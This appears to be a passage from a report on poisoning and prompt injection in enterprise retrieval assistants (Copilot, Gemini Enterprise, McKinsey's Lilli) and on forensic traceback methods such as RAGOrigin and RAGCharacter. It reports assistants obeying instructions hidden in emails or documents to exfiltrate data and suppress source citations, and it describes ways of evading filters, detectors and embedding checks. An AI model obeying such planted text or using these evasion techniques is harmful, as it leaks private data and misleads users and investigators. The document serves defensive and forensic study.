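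A filter for instructions in documents is more promising against Eve, because the plain false report failed without instructions. The website recommends Prompt Shields, Microsoft's detector for such text. But legitimate documents contain instructions too. RoyChowdhury and colleagues give the example of a tutorial on summarising sales reports, which the assistant may need to follow. One of their attack texts simply presented its file as the latest information and the others as outdated, as an honest update might.

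Microsoft also lets administrators exclude whole sites from Copilot. According to a Microsoft notice, a control called restricted content discovery stops content from the chosen sites from appearing in Copilot or Microsoft 365 search. This suits a folder that many people can write to and few need answers from, but it doesn't help with a sales folder that Copilot is supposed to search.

For tracing, the audit log is more useful than the citation. According to Microsoft's November 2025 documentation, each Copilot record identifies the user, the time and the files Copilot accessed, and Microsoft's standard auditing includes these records automatically. The list of files should include Eve's report even if the answer doesn't link to it. The record doesn't show which file caused the false claim. Its documented fields for a file include a name and location but no author, so the investigator has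 to look up the write event in SharePoint's own log. The record also has a flag for attempts to get around the assistant's rules, but the flag applies to the user's prompt, and Bob's was innocent.

For a time, the list of files was unreliable. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot could summarise a file without recording it if the user asked for no link to the file. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman wrote that Microsoft rated the flaw "important", scheduled a full fix for 17 August and had no plans to tell customers. Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. Office 365 for IT Pros repeated the test on 22 August, after the fix, and reported in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) that the record listed the files again.

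The flaw may have affected attacks like Eve's, since her request for anonymity also stopped Copilot from linking to a file. If a request inside a file affected the audit log the same way a user's request did, the most useful evidence would have been missing from both the log and the answer. Neither Korman nor RoyChowdhury and colleagues reported testing this. An investigator examining an answer from before the fix should not treat an empty list as proof that Copilot used no files.

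### EchoLeak and GeminiJack

An outsider can sometimes do as much with an email as Eve did as an employee. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs used one email to make Copilot leak company data. The recipient didn't have to open the email or click on anything. When the recipient asked Copilot a related question, it retrieved the email, followed the instructions in it and put private information into a web address that the browser loaded automatically.

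The researchers got past Microsoft's filter by writing the instructions as if for a human reader. They also wrote a long email covering many office topics, so that its chunks would match many different questions. As in ConfusedPilot, a sentence in the text stopped Copilot from mentioning its source. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The official entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft told the researchers that the flaw had affected no customers.

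GeminiJack worked in much the same way on Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies. Noma Security discovered that an attacker could share a document about budgets and wait for an employee to search for that subject. Gemini would then collect other company data and send it out. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reports that Google confirmed the findings and said it had dealt with the flaw. The fix changed how the product works with its retrieval and indexing systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*.

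In the GeminiJack attack, the employee still received the budget information they asked for. Nobody would have complained about a wrong answer, so a trace like the one in the refund case would never have started. A company would have to notice the outgoing data, then use the retrieval records to find the shared document.

After the patches, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) listed another Copilot flaw on 4 June 2026, in the same technical category as EchoLeak. These attacks begin with a file or message that has an owner or sender, but an attacker with write access to the document store itself can change a text without sharing anything. That was the danger with McKinsey's assistant Lilli.

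## McKinsey's Lilli: write access to a live document store

Lilli is an AI assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey launched in 2023 for its own staff. It answers from decades of the firm's research, and consultants use it for client work. On 28 February 2026, an AI agent run by CodeWall, a small security company, got into Lilli's live database. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent started without a password and could read and write to the whole database within two hours.

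Nobody has reported that the agent, or anyone else, poisoned Lilli's documents. The case matters for tracing because an attacker who edits a database row directly bypasses the upload form, so the provenance record may still name the document's original author.

### How the agent got in

CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack, a technology news site, that he asked a model to find well-known organisations with published rules for outside security testers. It suggested McKinsey, and the break-in cost about $20 in model usage.

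The agent found public documentation for more than 200 interfaces that let other programs communicate with Lilli. Of these, 22 accepted requests without a login, and one of the 22 had a flaw that let an outsider send commands to the database. Security specialists have known about this type of flaw since the 1990s, but McKinsey's scanners had missed this one in Lilli, which had been in use for over two years.

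CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the open interfaces the next day. CodeWall's account, published on 9 March, listed 3.68 million document chunks, 728,000 files, 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts. It also listed 95 configurations with Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives with each question.

Lilli's store holds 3.68 million chunks, about as many as the ones in the PoisonedRAG experiments. Five planted texts would be one in every 736,000 chunks. But PoisonedRAG tested a plain similarity search. Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's chief technology and platform officer, told The Stack in early 2025 that Lilli also searches by keyword, reorders the results with a second model and checks the best ones for relevance. PoisonedRAG's success rates may not apply to a system with these extra steps.

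### What McKinsey confirmed and disputed

McKinsey responded on 11 March 2026 with a short *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool*. The Financial Times article *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* added details from an unnamed person close to the firm.

| Point | CodeWall's account | McKinsey's side |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | Open to anyone, without a login | Confirmed, and fixed within hours |
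| 728,000 files | Exposed, with sensitive names and download addresses | According to the unnamed person, the files were in separate storage and "never at risk" |
| Client data | Chats about client work readable as plain text | No evidence that CodeWall or any other outsider accessed client data |
| 3.68 million chunks | Readable | Not mentioned in the statement |
| Write access | To the entire production database | Not mentioned in the statement |
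| Poisoning | None reported | None reported |

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (Kiledjian, 2026), an independent analysis, distinguishes the data the agent could have reached from the data it opened and the data it copied. CodeWall's large numbers mostly cover data the agent could have reached, whereas McKinsey's investigators looked for signs of actual access.

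Outsiders can't check the numbers, because CodeWall published no screenshots or hashes. Kiledjian suspects that some may be row counts, and finds too little technical detail to support the claim of full access within two hours. CodeWall sells this kind of testing, so its post is also an advertisement. However, Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the post before agreeing on a publication date. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to any badly wrong figures.

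The claim about write access is especially hard to assess. CodeWall described its testing as "verification-only" and didn't report making a trial change. Its example of a harmful change was rewriting a system prompt, and it said the prompts were stored in the vulnerable database. It listed the document chunks under a separate heading, "Beyond the Database", and said only that anyone could read them. An intruder could plausibly have altered the chunks too, but CodeWall didn't establish that.

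McKinsey's statement deals with whether someone read confidential data. A company could answer "no" to that question without having checked whether anyone changed data. *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), an article from Wharton business school's Accountable AI Lab, advises companies to ask after such an incident whether anyone altered the model's behaviour and whether they need to recheck its answers. McKinsey's statement doesn't address either question.

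McKinsey said it had found no evidence that any other unauthorised party had accessed client data, but it didn't say how far back its logs went. Kiledjian considers the nine days between discovery and publication a short time to rule out earlier use of the flaw.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* classifies the case as unauthorised access to a live system. The entry doesn't mention any altered documents or wrong answers, and its only attached report is CodeWall's own.

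### A changed row under an honest author's name

An intruder with write access to a table of chunks like Lilli's could change a growth forecast from 3% to 8% in a chunk from a genuine market study. The row would keep its identifier, its file path and any field that names the author. The upload log would still show, correctly, that a consultant uploaded the study two years ago. Lilli's answers cite their source documents, so an answer with the false forecast would probably link to the real study.

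All of these records point to the consultant, and the intruder didn't have to forge any of them. In the Copilot experiment, Eve wanted to remove the link to her file, but this intruder would want to keep the link because it gives the false number a respectable source. The attack's weakness is that anyone who opens the study will see 3%.

The intruder also takes over the chunk's place in the search results. Unlike a newly planted text, this chunk may already come up for questions about the market. In a basic system, the database doesn't recompute the embedding when the text changes, so if the intruder edits only the text, the similarity search ranks the chunk exactly as before. Keyword search and reordering may use the new text, but one changed digit is unlikely to affect them much.

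An investigator can check whether a chunk was changed by embedding its current text again and comparing the result with the stored embedding. If they differ by more than rounding error, the text has probably changed since the system indexed it. The check requires the same version of the embedding model, because changing a single digit in the text alters the embedding only slightly. A careful intruder could avoid detection by this check by also replacing the stored embedding.

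An intruder who changes the system prompt can alter the answers while leaving every chunk correct. An investigator who removes the retrieved chunks one at a time would keep getting the false answer. The next test is to ask the question again with a trusted older copy of the prompt. CodeWall noted that Lilli's prompts also controlled how it cited sources, so an intruder could have changed the citations in the same step.

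### Audit logs, hashes and backups

CodeWall wrote that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute, because the trail depends on whether the company logs database changes and keeps old versions of its configurations. The same is true of a modified chunk.

A **database audit log** can record the command that made the change, including the new text, the time and the database account. In a break-in like this one, that account would normally belong to Lilli's own software, since the command arrives through one of its interfaces. The investigator can match the time against the web server's log and may get a network address. But the interface didn't require a login, so the trace is missing one of its six links, the user account, and the investigator has to get from the network address to a person some other way. This was easy in CodeWall's case because CodeWall emailed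 McKinsey.

Lilli handles more than 500,000 prompts a month, so a full log would be enormous. Investigators can narrow it down by looking for commands that don't fit the interface they came through. The flawed interface saved users' searches by adding rows to the search history, so a command sent through it to edit a market study would be suspicious.

Hashes can reveal altered chunks if the company computes one for each chunk at ingestion and stores them where Lilli's database account can't write. If a hash is in the same row as its text, an intruder can replace both. One server could probably recompute 3.68 million hashes in minutes, so a nightly check is realistic. A mismatch shows which chunk changed and narrows the time of the change to one day, but doesn't show who made it. The test on UK building regulations had a related safeguard, a list of approved files, but Lilli's hashes have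 to cover the chunks as well, because an intruder can alter those without changing the files.

The investigator also can't recover the old text from a hash. They need a backup for that, and backups can help date the change too. Suppose the company has 30 nightly backups and the false forecast is in the live database. The investigator checks a backup from the middle of the period, then keeps halving the range that must contain the change. Five checks are enough to find the first altered backup. If the oldest backup already contains the false number, the change happened before the backups began, and the investigator can't recover the original text from them.

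The source file may still have the original text. The investigator can extract the study's text again with the same parser and compare it with the stored chunk. If McKinsey kept its files in separate storage, as the unnamed person said, an intruder who could write only to the database couldn't have altered them.

Rebuilding the index from those files would also repair the chunk. Unlike in Eric's refund test, there is no poisoned source to revoke first, so a routine rebuild could remove the false forecast before anyone complains. The only evidence of the false text would then be in a backup or a saved retrieval log.

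### Has an intruder ever poisoned a company's store?

As of early December 2026, no intruder is publicly known to have used stolen credentials to poison a company's document store. The public evidence consists of experiments, security tests, and break-ins where the intruder could apparently have changed data but didn't report doing so.

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, rates techniques by the evidence that they work. According to its *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces the catalogue, lists RAG Poisoning as "demonstrated" and includes a case study of a 2024 exercise in which the security company PromptArmor targeted the AI assistant in Slack, a workplace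 chat service.

CodeWall then tested McKinsey's two main rivals. *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* describes an interface at Boston Consulting Group that ran database commands without requiring a login, through a service account with full write privileges. CodeWall warned that an intruder could have altered the data behind BCG's advice to clients.

The test at Bain was closer to a case of stolen credentials. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, the agent found a working username and password in code that Bain's website sent to every visitor. It logged in within 18 minutes, then used a second flaw to gain a service account that could read from and write to 11 databases. CodeWall reported no changes at either firm. The exposed data was mostly tables of purchases, salaries and similar records, so neither case involved a document store like Lilli's.

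Bain's activity log shows why logs can be unreliable for attribution. It contained 36,869 login tokens, each valid for a year and listed next to the email address of the employee it belonged to. An intruder who could read the log could use the tokens to act as those employees, and later entries might then carry the employees' names. The thieves in the Salesloft Drift case also got in with stolen tokens. Bain replaced the exposed password within a day of hearing from CodeWall, but CodeWall had also found a way to create new accounts, and an intruder could have kept using those accounts after the password changed.

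The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such poisoning doesn't happen. Someone who poisons a store benefits from keeping quiet, unlike a thief who has to contact the victim to demand a ransom. A company could also easily miss an attack on one topic, as the PoisonedRAG experiment suggested, or mistake a poisoned answer for an ordinary model error. Security organisations are preparing for the possibility, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) includes steps for detecting and responding to RAG poisoning.

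But intruders may also have little reason to poison documents. Someone with access to Lilli's database could have copied 46.5 million chat messages and tried to sell them the same day. An intruder who planted a false growth forecast would earn nothing until a consultant asked a question that retrieved it, believed the answer and persuaded a client to act on it.

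## RAGOrigin: from a wrong answer to the texts behind it

In the refund case, the investigator found the chunk behind the wrong answer by running the question twenty times with it and twenty times without it. This works when one text is responsible. If an attacker has planted five, removing only one at a time could make each look harmless, because the other four usually still produce the false answer.

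RAGForensics and RAGOrigin automate traceback and can handle several planted texts at once. Each takes a question and the wrong answer a user reported, and returns a list of suspect texts. The nine people who developed RAGOrigin include all seven who developed RAGForensics, so when RAGOrigin outperforms RAGForensics in their tests, the team is comparing its new design with its old one.

### RAGForensics: judging one text at a time

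Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, presented RAGForensics as the first traceback system for RAG. A planted text can do harm only if the retriever picks it, so the system starts with the texts most similar to the question instead of searching the whole store:

1. It retrieves the *K* texts most similar to the question.
2. A language model reads each text together with the question and the wrong answer, and judges whether the text pushes towards that answer.
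3. The system sets aside the texts that do, and retrieves again from the rest of the store.
4. It stops when it has found *K* harmless texts.

Suppose *K* is 5 and two of the first five texts about refunds are planted. RAGForensics sets those two aside and retrieves again, which brings back the three harmless texts and two new ones. If the new ones are also harmless, it stops. Planting more texts for one question makes the loop run longer, but accuracy stayed high in tests with up to 40 planted texts per question.

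The instructions tell the judging model to ignore whether a text is true, because a claim it recognizes as false might otherwise affect its judgment. The company also doesn't need access to the internals of the retriever or the model, which it often won't have if it pays to use someone else's.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics against three attacks on three question collections, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. It labelled 97.4% to 99.6% of the texts correctly, with a false positive rate of at most 2.7% and a false negative rate of at most 3.2%. They also tried asking the answering model to explain which texts it had used, but this missed 17% to 33% of PoisonedRAG's texts, so an assistant's own account of its sources is poor evidence.

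A separate team, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), later rebuilt RAGForensics with three small open models in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*. Their version detected 85% to 99% of PoisonedRAG attacks and took 5 to 17 seconds per question. They counted attacks detected, not texts labelled correctly, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but the method clearly works when others implement it.

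When Zhang and colleagues deleted the texts RAGForensics had flagged, the attacks stopped working on two of the three collections but still succeeded 6% to 12% of the time on HotpotQA. The system answered only 40% to 84% of the questions correctly, probably because the retriever often hadn't found a text with the right answer. They raised this to at least 96% by adding a correct text for each question and telling the model to trust texts with a special marker. An attacker who learned the marker could use it too, so a company would have to remove the marker from anything users upload.

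RAGForensics can trace only targeted attacks, which aim at one particular answer. An untargeted attack tries to make answers wrong in any way. The reported answer may then be a random error that doesn't match any planted text, so the judge can't identify the planted texts by comparing them with the answer.

### How RAGOrigin chooses and scores texts

The judging model in RAGForensics reads the planted text, so the text can mislead it. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGOrigin, which replaces that model's judgement with measurements. The paper is in the programme of the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a major academic conference.

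RAGOrigin first decides how many texts to examine. It ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question and divides the ranking into groups of *K* texts. The language model answers the question from the first group alone, then from the second group alone, and so on. Another model checks whether each answer has the same meaning as the reported wrong answer. The search stops when half of the groups tried so far have failed to reproduce that wrong answer.

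With *K* = 5, if the first group reproduces the error and the second doesn't, the search stops at ten texts. If the first two groups both reproduce it, the search continues for at least two more groups, to a total of at least 20 texts. Zhang and colleagues say the search usually ends within a few dozen texts.

RAGOrigin examines more than the five texts that the model received, for two reasons. First, a planted text in sixth place would move into the top five as soon as somebody deleted those above it. Second, RAGOrigin needs harmless texts for comparison. It always divides the texts it examines into "poisoned" and "harmless", so if all five are planted, it has to get some of them wrong. When the researchers limited it to the top five, it missed 35% to 80% of the planted texts in six of nine attacks.

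The stopping rule can still leave planted texts behind. If the second group doesn't reproduce the error, RAGOrigin stops before checking a planted text ranked twelfth. Even after the clean-up, that text probably won't affect the same question, but it might affect a differently worded one. The investigator also misses an upload whose time and account they could have compared with those of the others.

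RAGOrigin then gives each text *u* three scores. The similarity score is the one that the retriever already uses. For the question score, a language model reads the text, and the system measures how well the model can then predict the words of the question *q*:

question score(*u*) = average of log P(next word of *q* | *u*, earlier words of *q*)

The answer score measures how well the model predicts the reported wrong answer *r* after reading both the text and the question:

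answer score(*u*) = average of log P(next word of *r* | *u*, *q*, earlier words of *r*)

Logarithms of probabilities are negative, and a score closer to zero means a better prediction. The score is −0.69 if the model gives every word a probability of 0.5, and −4.61 if it gives every word 0.01. Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities for text the user supplies, so RAGOrigin gets them from a smaller open model.

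The three scores have different scales, so RAGOrigin standardises each one by subtracting its average over the examined texts and dividing by its standard deviation. The mean of the three standardised values, written *z* here, is the responsibility score:

responsibility(*u*) = [*z*(similarity) + *z*(question score) + *z*(answer score)] / 3

Finally, a standard clustering method splits the texts into two groups, keeping the responsibility scores within each group as close together as possible. RAGOrigin flags the group with the higher average score. Nobody has to choose a cut-off or guess how many texts the attacker planted.

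### A worked example

Suppose an attacker has planted two texts about refunds, a policy and a help page. Each begins with a customer's question, as PoisonedRAG's texts do. To keep the example small, let *K* be 3. The first three texts make the model answer "180 days". When given the next three, it replies that it can't find the answer, so the search stops after six texts. The scores in this example are invented.

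| Text | Similarity | Question score | Answer score | Responsibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted policy, 180 days | 0.94 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 1.33 |
| Planted help page, 180 days | 0.92 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 1.20 |
| Real policy, 30 days | 0.82 | −1.6 | −3.2 | −0.27 |
| Warranty terms, 180 days | 0.76 | −2.2 | −1.2 | −0.26 |
| Return shipping | 0.74 | −1.9 | −3.5 | −0.74 |
| Gift cards | 0.68 | −2.6 | −3.6 | −1.24 |

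The average similarity is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.094, so the planted policy's standardised similarity is (0.94 − 0.81) / 0.094, or 1.38. Its other two standardised scores are 1.38 and 1.22, and the mean of all three is 1.33. The warranty terms also contain the number 180, which gives them a fairly high answer score, but they aren't about returns, and their other two scores lower their mean. The gap between 1.20 and −0.26 is wide, and the clustering flags only the two planted texts.

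Now suppose the attacker plants ordinary-looking documents that don't copy the question, like the altered policy in the original refund case. The planted policy might then have a similarity of 0.84 and a question score of −1.5, and the help page 0.81 and −1.7, with everything else unchanged. The responsibility scores become 1.17 and 0.79 for the planted texts, 0.28 for the real policy, and −0.16, −0.54 and −1.54 for the rest. The clustering now groups the real policy with the planted texts, so a company that automatically deleted everything RAGOrigin flagged would also delete its own refund policy.

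This happens because the false policy and the true one cover the same subject. Two of the three scores measure how closely a text fits the question, and only the answer score depends on the number of days. The first two therefore can't separate the policies unless the attacker has made the false one fit the question unusually well.

To simulate a malicious administrator, Zhang and colleagues deleted every text with the correct answer from the store and repeated their Natural Questions tests. RAGOrigin's false positive rate, which had been up to 3%, fell to zero for all nine attacks. So the few harmless texts it had wrongly flagged were probably mostly the ones with the right answer, which are the worst ones to delete.

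### What an error rate of 3% means

The main tests covered nine attack methods and five question collections, with stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The researchers collected 100 successful attacks for each pairing of method and collection. RAGOrigin's false positive rate was at most 3%, and it missed almost none of the planted texts. It did equally well when the researchers combined three of the stores into one with 16.7 million texts. On another dataset, with long, open-ended answers, neither kind of error exceeded 1%. In total, the researchers tested 15 attack methods.

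The false positive rate covers only the texts that RAGOrigin examined. A 3% rate across the whole Natural Questions store would mean about 80,000 harmless texts flagged, but the results of a weak rival method show that RAGOrigin examined very few texts. That method flagged practically nothing on Natural Questions and still classified 50% to 64% of the texts correctly, so planted texts must have made up the other 36% to 50%. With five planted texts per question, RAGOrigin examined about 10 to 14 texts per reported error. For the attack with the 3% rate, it would have flagged roughly one harmless text for every four reported errors, which a person can easily check.

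Planted texts were also unusually common among the texts examined. In most tests, the attacker planted five texts for each question, and in one test the number ranged from 5 to 50. Attacks like AuthChain and DenialRAG need only one. A single planted text could still stand out, but it can't form a cluster with similar texts. The high accuracy in these tests doesn't show that RAGOrigin would separate a single planted text from a real policy on the same subject.

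Zhang and colleagues also tried ContextCite and AttriBoT, two general methods for measuring how much each text contributes to an answer. ContextCite missed 24% to 36% of the planted texts, and AttriBoT missed 33% to 52%. The researchers blame each method's use of a single measure. AttriBoT probably also misses texts because it estimates what would happen if one text were missing. If there are five planted texts, the other four can still produce the wrong answer. RAGOrigin avoids this problem by scoring each text on its own.

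Combining the three scores reduced false positives. When the researchers used only one, the false positive rate rose to as much as 10% to 15%, depending on the score.

### Attacks that make the assistant refuse

The two systems differed most on attacks that make an assistant refuse to answer, as Eve's confidentiality notice did with Copilot. RAGForensics missed at most 1% of the planted texts on Natural Questions when the attack aimed at a false answer, but it missed 61% to 80% for the four attacks that aimed at refusals. The table shows how many it missed on two collections, and how often each attack still worked after the researchers deleted the texts it found.

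| Attack | Texts missed, Natural Questions | Success after deletion, Natural Questions | Texts missed, HotpotQA | Success after deletion, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | 61% | 68% | 84% | 89% |
| BadRAG | 79% | 78% | 77% | 69% |
| Phantom | 79% | 90% | 87% | 74% |
| AgentPoison | 80% | 93% | 54% | 56% |

RAGOrigin missed none of these texts, to the nearest percent, and none of the attacks worked after the clean-up.

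In one failed case, the planted text repeated a question about elephants and added an instruction to reply with a standard refusal. The judging model labelled the text harmless. Its explanation was that the text merely restated the question and that the refusal was an ordinary disclaimer about false information, though it also noted that the text and the refusal were consistent with each other. The text makes the refusal much more probable, and RAGOrigin's answer score measures that effect directly instead of relying on a model's judgment of the text.

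This is a weakness of RAGForensics, but perhaps not of every system that uses a model as a judge. A judge whose instructions mention refusals as a possible attack goal might do much better, but the comparison didn't include one. All four attacks also used the same refusal sentence.

### Attackers who know the method

An attacker who knows how RAGOrigin works will try to lower the responsibility score. The similarity score is hard to attack because a text that is less similar to the question may not be retrieved at all, but the other two scores don't have this protection.

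Zhang and colleagues designed three such attacks. In the first, the attacker adds a harmless passage about the same question to each planted text. In the second, the attacker adds a planted text for a different question, so the combined text is less related to either question. In the third, a search program finds a string of characters that lowers both the question score and the answer score. Against these attacks, RAGOrigin's false positive rate rose to at most 4%, and it missed at most 3% of the planted texts.

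The RAGOrigin paper also tests an attack that splits a false claim between two texts that work only together. This should be a difficult case for RAGOrigin, because neither text has much effect on its own and the answer score is calculated for one text at a time. RAGOrigin still missed at most 2% of these texts. However, each text began with the target question, which kept the similarity and question scores high, and a careful attacker might leave the question out.

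*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, reports that defences that look successful routinely fail once attackers adapt to them. In one case, an adapted attack made detectors miss up to about 96% of poisoned documents. Another survey, *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), warns that traceback can become less accurate when the attacker rewords the poisoned text, or when planted and harmless documents have a combined effect. RAGOrigin did well with reworded questions and reworded error reports, but those tests don't cover everything an attacker could do to the planted texts themselves.

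### Speed, cost and the reviewers' concern

RAGOrigin took 1.3 to 2.2 seconds to trace one reported error on a machine with eight Nvidia A800 processors, which are expensive chips for running AI models. Answering an ordinary question took about 1.3 seconds. Tracing cost at most $0.0004 per error, but this seems to cover only the fees for GPT-4o-mini, since the researchers list methods that run entirely on their own machines as free. The processors would add to the cost, though a company could use them for other work when it has no errors to trace.

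RAGOrigin's speed depends on doing many calculations at once, and the conference's reviewers worried that delays could become prohibitive on weaker hardware. Suppose it examines 50 texts with *K* = 5. It needs ten trial answers, ten comparisons with the reported error and 100 scoring runs, or 120 runs in total. At half a second each, one after another, the trace takes a minute.

A minute is fine for a single complaint about refunds. But a large public service that received 10,000 reports a day would need almost seven days of computing for each day's reports, so the concern about computing time is justified there. Such a service could group similar complaints and trace each group once, or use a smaller model for scoring. RAGOrigin's false positive rate was still at most 4% when the researchers replaced the 8-billion-parameter scoring model with a 0.5-billion-parameter one.

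### Unnoticed errors, false reports and deleted texts

Both systems start only after somebody notices a wrong answer. A customer who reads "180 days" is more likely to be pleased than suspicious, and the company may not learn of the error until it rejects a late return.

Chen and colleagues designed TRACE to detect attacks before the assistant answers. It looks for words that strongly influence the model and recur in several of the retrieved texts, so it doesn't need to know the wrong answer. With balanced settings, it caught 88% of attacks but also raised an alarm on 13% of questions with no attack. The false alarm rate rose to 39% on a small set of questions for which several genuine texts supported the right answer, because genuine texts that agree can also share influential words. The balanced settings also require the suspicious words to appear in at least four retrieved texts, so TRACE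 would normally miss an attack that planted only one.

A more serious problem is that RAGForensics and RAGOrigin both assume that error reports are honest. Suppose someone falsely reports that the answer "30 days" is wrong. The text that most strongly supports that answer is the company's real policy, so RAGOrigin would flag it. If the company deletes flagged texts automatically, this person has removed a document they had no right to edit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this kind of attack and recommend that a human check the results. The reviewers also raised it, and questioned whether it is realistic to assume honest reports in a service with untrusted users.

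An honest report can also concern a wrong answer that no attacker caused. The model may have learned something false during training. The RAGOrigin paper suggests asking the model the same question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the documents are probably not to blame. The paper reports that this check identified 97% of such errors in tests on public facts.

The check is less useful for private facts. If an assistant misreads a genuine 180-day warranty as a refund period, the model won't repeat the mistake without the document, and the company would wrongly suspect poisoning. An old policy that somebody forgot to delete would cause the same confusion, because traceback finds texts that influenced an answer, and an outdated file can influence it as much as a malicious one.

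Both systems also rely on the poisoned text still being in the store. The researchers tested ordinary changes to the store by adding ten relevant texts per question between the error and the trace, which made almost no difference. But in the Copilot experiment, Eve could delete her report soon after Bob read the answer, and then no search of the current store would find it.

In that case, RAGForensics would find *K* harmless texts and return an empty list, which would at least show the investigator that the cause is missing. But RAGOrigin's published stopping rule requires exactly half of the groups to reproduce the error. If none do, the rule is never satisfied, so a company would need to add a limit. It would also have to skip the clustering, which always flags some texts, even if all of them are harmless.

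A saved copy of the text the model received would solve most of this. An operator can also run either system on a backup from the time of the answer, but the backup must include the search index, because the index can differ from the files.

RAGOrigin also handles only single questions, not longer conversations, where the cause of an error might lie several messages back. Like RAGForensics, it can trace only targeted attacks.

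### The result is a text, not an uploader

*Who Taught the Lie?* presents RAGOrigin, which traces a wrong answer to a list of texts. Like embeddings, its scores can't show who uploaded a text, because they depend only on the question, the wrong answer and the words of each text.

In the refund case, RAGOrigin could replace the repeated runs with and without the suspect chunk. The investigator would still have to trace the chunk to its file, the upload, the account and the person. If each of the five steps in a trace is 90% reliable, improving the first to 99% raises the whole trace's reliability only from about 59% to 65%.

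A flagged text may also come from someone who did nothing wrong, as with Bob's planning memo containing Eve's false sales figures. RAGOrigin should flag the memo along with any copy of Eve's report still in the store, but it can't determine which came first. The investigator has to get the dates from the upload logs, and these can be misleading if Eve deleted her original and shared it again later.

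Several flagged texts can help with attribution, though. For example, five uploads from different accounts but the same network address might point to stolen passwords.

The flagged chunk can also be too large to trace to one person. If six employees have edited a page that contains one false sentence, knowing that the page caused the error doesn't show whose edit to look for. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) therefore tries to trace the error to the exact words.

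## RAGCharacter: from a text to the exact words

Suppose somebody uses one of six editors' accounts to change "30 days" to "180 days" on the appliance company's genuine returns page. The record for the chunk containing the change probably names the employee who first uploaded the page, who may have done nothing wrong. Deleting the chunk would also delete correct information about receipts and packaging.

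Once RAGCharacter, Cui and Liu's method, finds the false phrase, an investigator can look for the first saved version of the page that contains it, then check which account saved that version.

### Masking and replaying

RAGCharacter works in two passes. The first runs RAG as usual and also saves the question, the ranked list of chunks, the model's exact input, each chunk's position in that input, and the answer.

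The second pass starts after an alarm, such as a customer's complaint. A program masks part of the saved input, sends the rest to the model again and checks whether the wrong answer disappears. As a shortcut, it first finds the highest-ranked chunk containing the wrong answer and masks only those words. If the model still gives the wrong answer, the program masks whole chunks, then sentences within the most influential chunk, then phrases. Finally, it cuts the best candidate into smaller pieces, down to a minimum of four characters.

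The default limits per round are five chunks, five sentences, 12 phrases and six cuts, which comes to roughly 30 model calls. RAGCharacter runs up to three rounds in case several phrases cause the error. It needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works with commercial models.

In an invented example, the assistant tells a customer that they have 180 days to return a blender. Two of the chunks it used contain "180 days". The higher-ranked one describes a motor warranty. The other comes from the returns page and has three sentences:

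> Customers can return appliances to any of our stores. They have 180 days from delivery to do so. Please bring the receipt and the original packaging.

| Replay | Masked text | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "180 days" in the warranty chunk | 180 days |
| 2 | The whole warranty chunk | 180 days |
| 3 | The whole returns chunk | No time limit found |
| 4 | The second sentence of the returns chunk | No time limit found |
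| 5 | "They have 180 days" | No time limit found |
| 6 | "180 days" in the returns chunk | No time limit found |

The shortcut fails because it picks the warranty. Masking the returns chunk removes the error. The program tests that chunk's second sentence first because that sentence contains the wrong answer. The company can now correct eight characters and keep the rest of the page.

In a real replay, an error can disappear by chance, and RAGCharacter runs each masked version only once. An investigator should therefore repeat the decisive test before accusing anyone.

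### How precisely RAGCharacter marks the words

Cui and Liu tested RAGCharacter on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, with six models and five attacks, two of which were versions of PoisonedRAG. They compared the set of characters it marked, *M*, with the true set, *T*:

overlap = |*M* ∩ *T*| / |*M* ∪ *T*|

over-selection = |*M* \ *T*| / |*M*|

Over-selection is the share of marked characters that don't belong to the true phrase. In the refund example, *T* is the eight characters of "180 days". A method that marked the whole 42-character sentence would have an overlap of 19% and an over-selection of 81%.

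The table gives the range of average scores across the five attacks. The adapted versions of RAGForensics and RAGOrigin first choose a chunk and then have a model extract a short phrase from it. Their scores cover only the four open models.

| Method | Overlap, Natural Questions | Overlap, MS-MARCO | Over-selection, Natural Questions | Over-selection, MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGCharacter | 84–97% | 67–94% | 0–13% | 0–23% |
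| RAGForensics, adapted | 29–70% | 19–63% | 29–71% | 33–81% |
| RAGOrigin, adapted | 30–81% | 30–68% | 18–71% | 31–69% |
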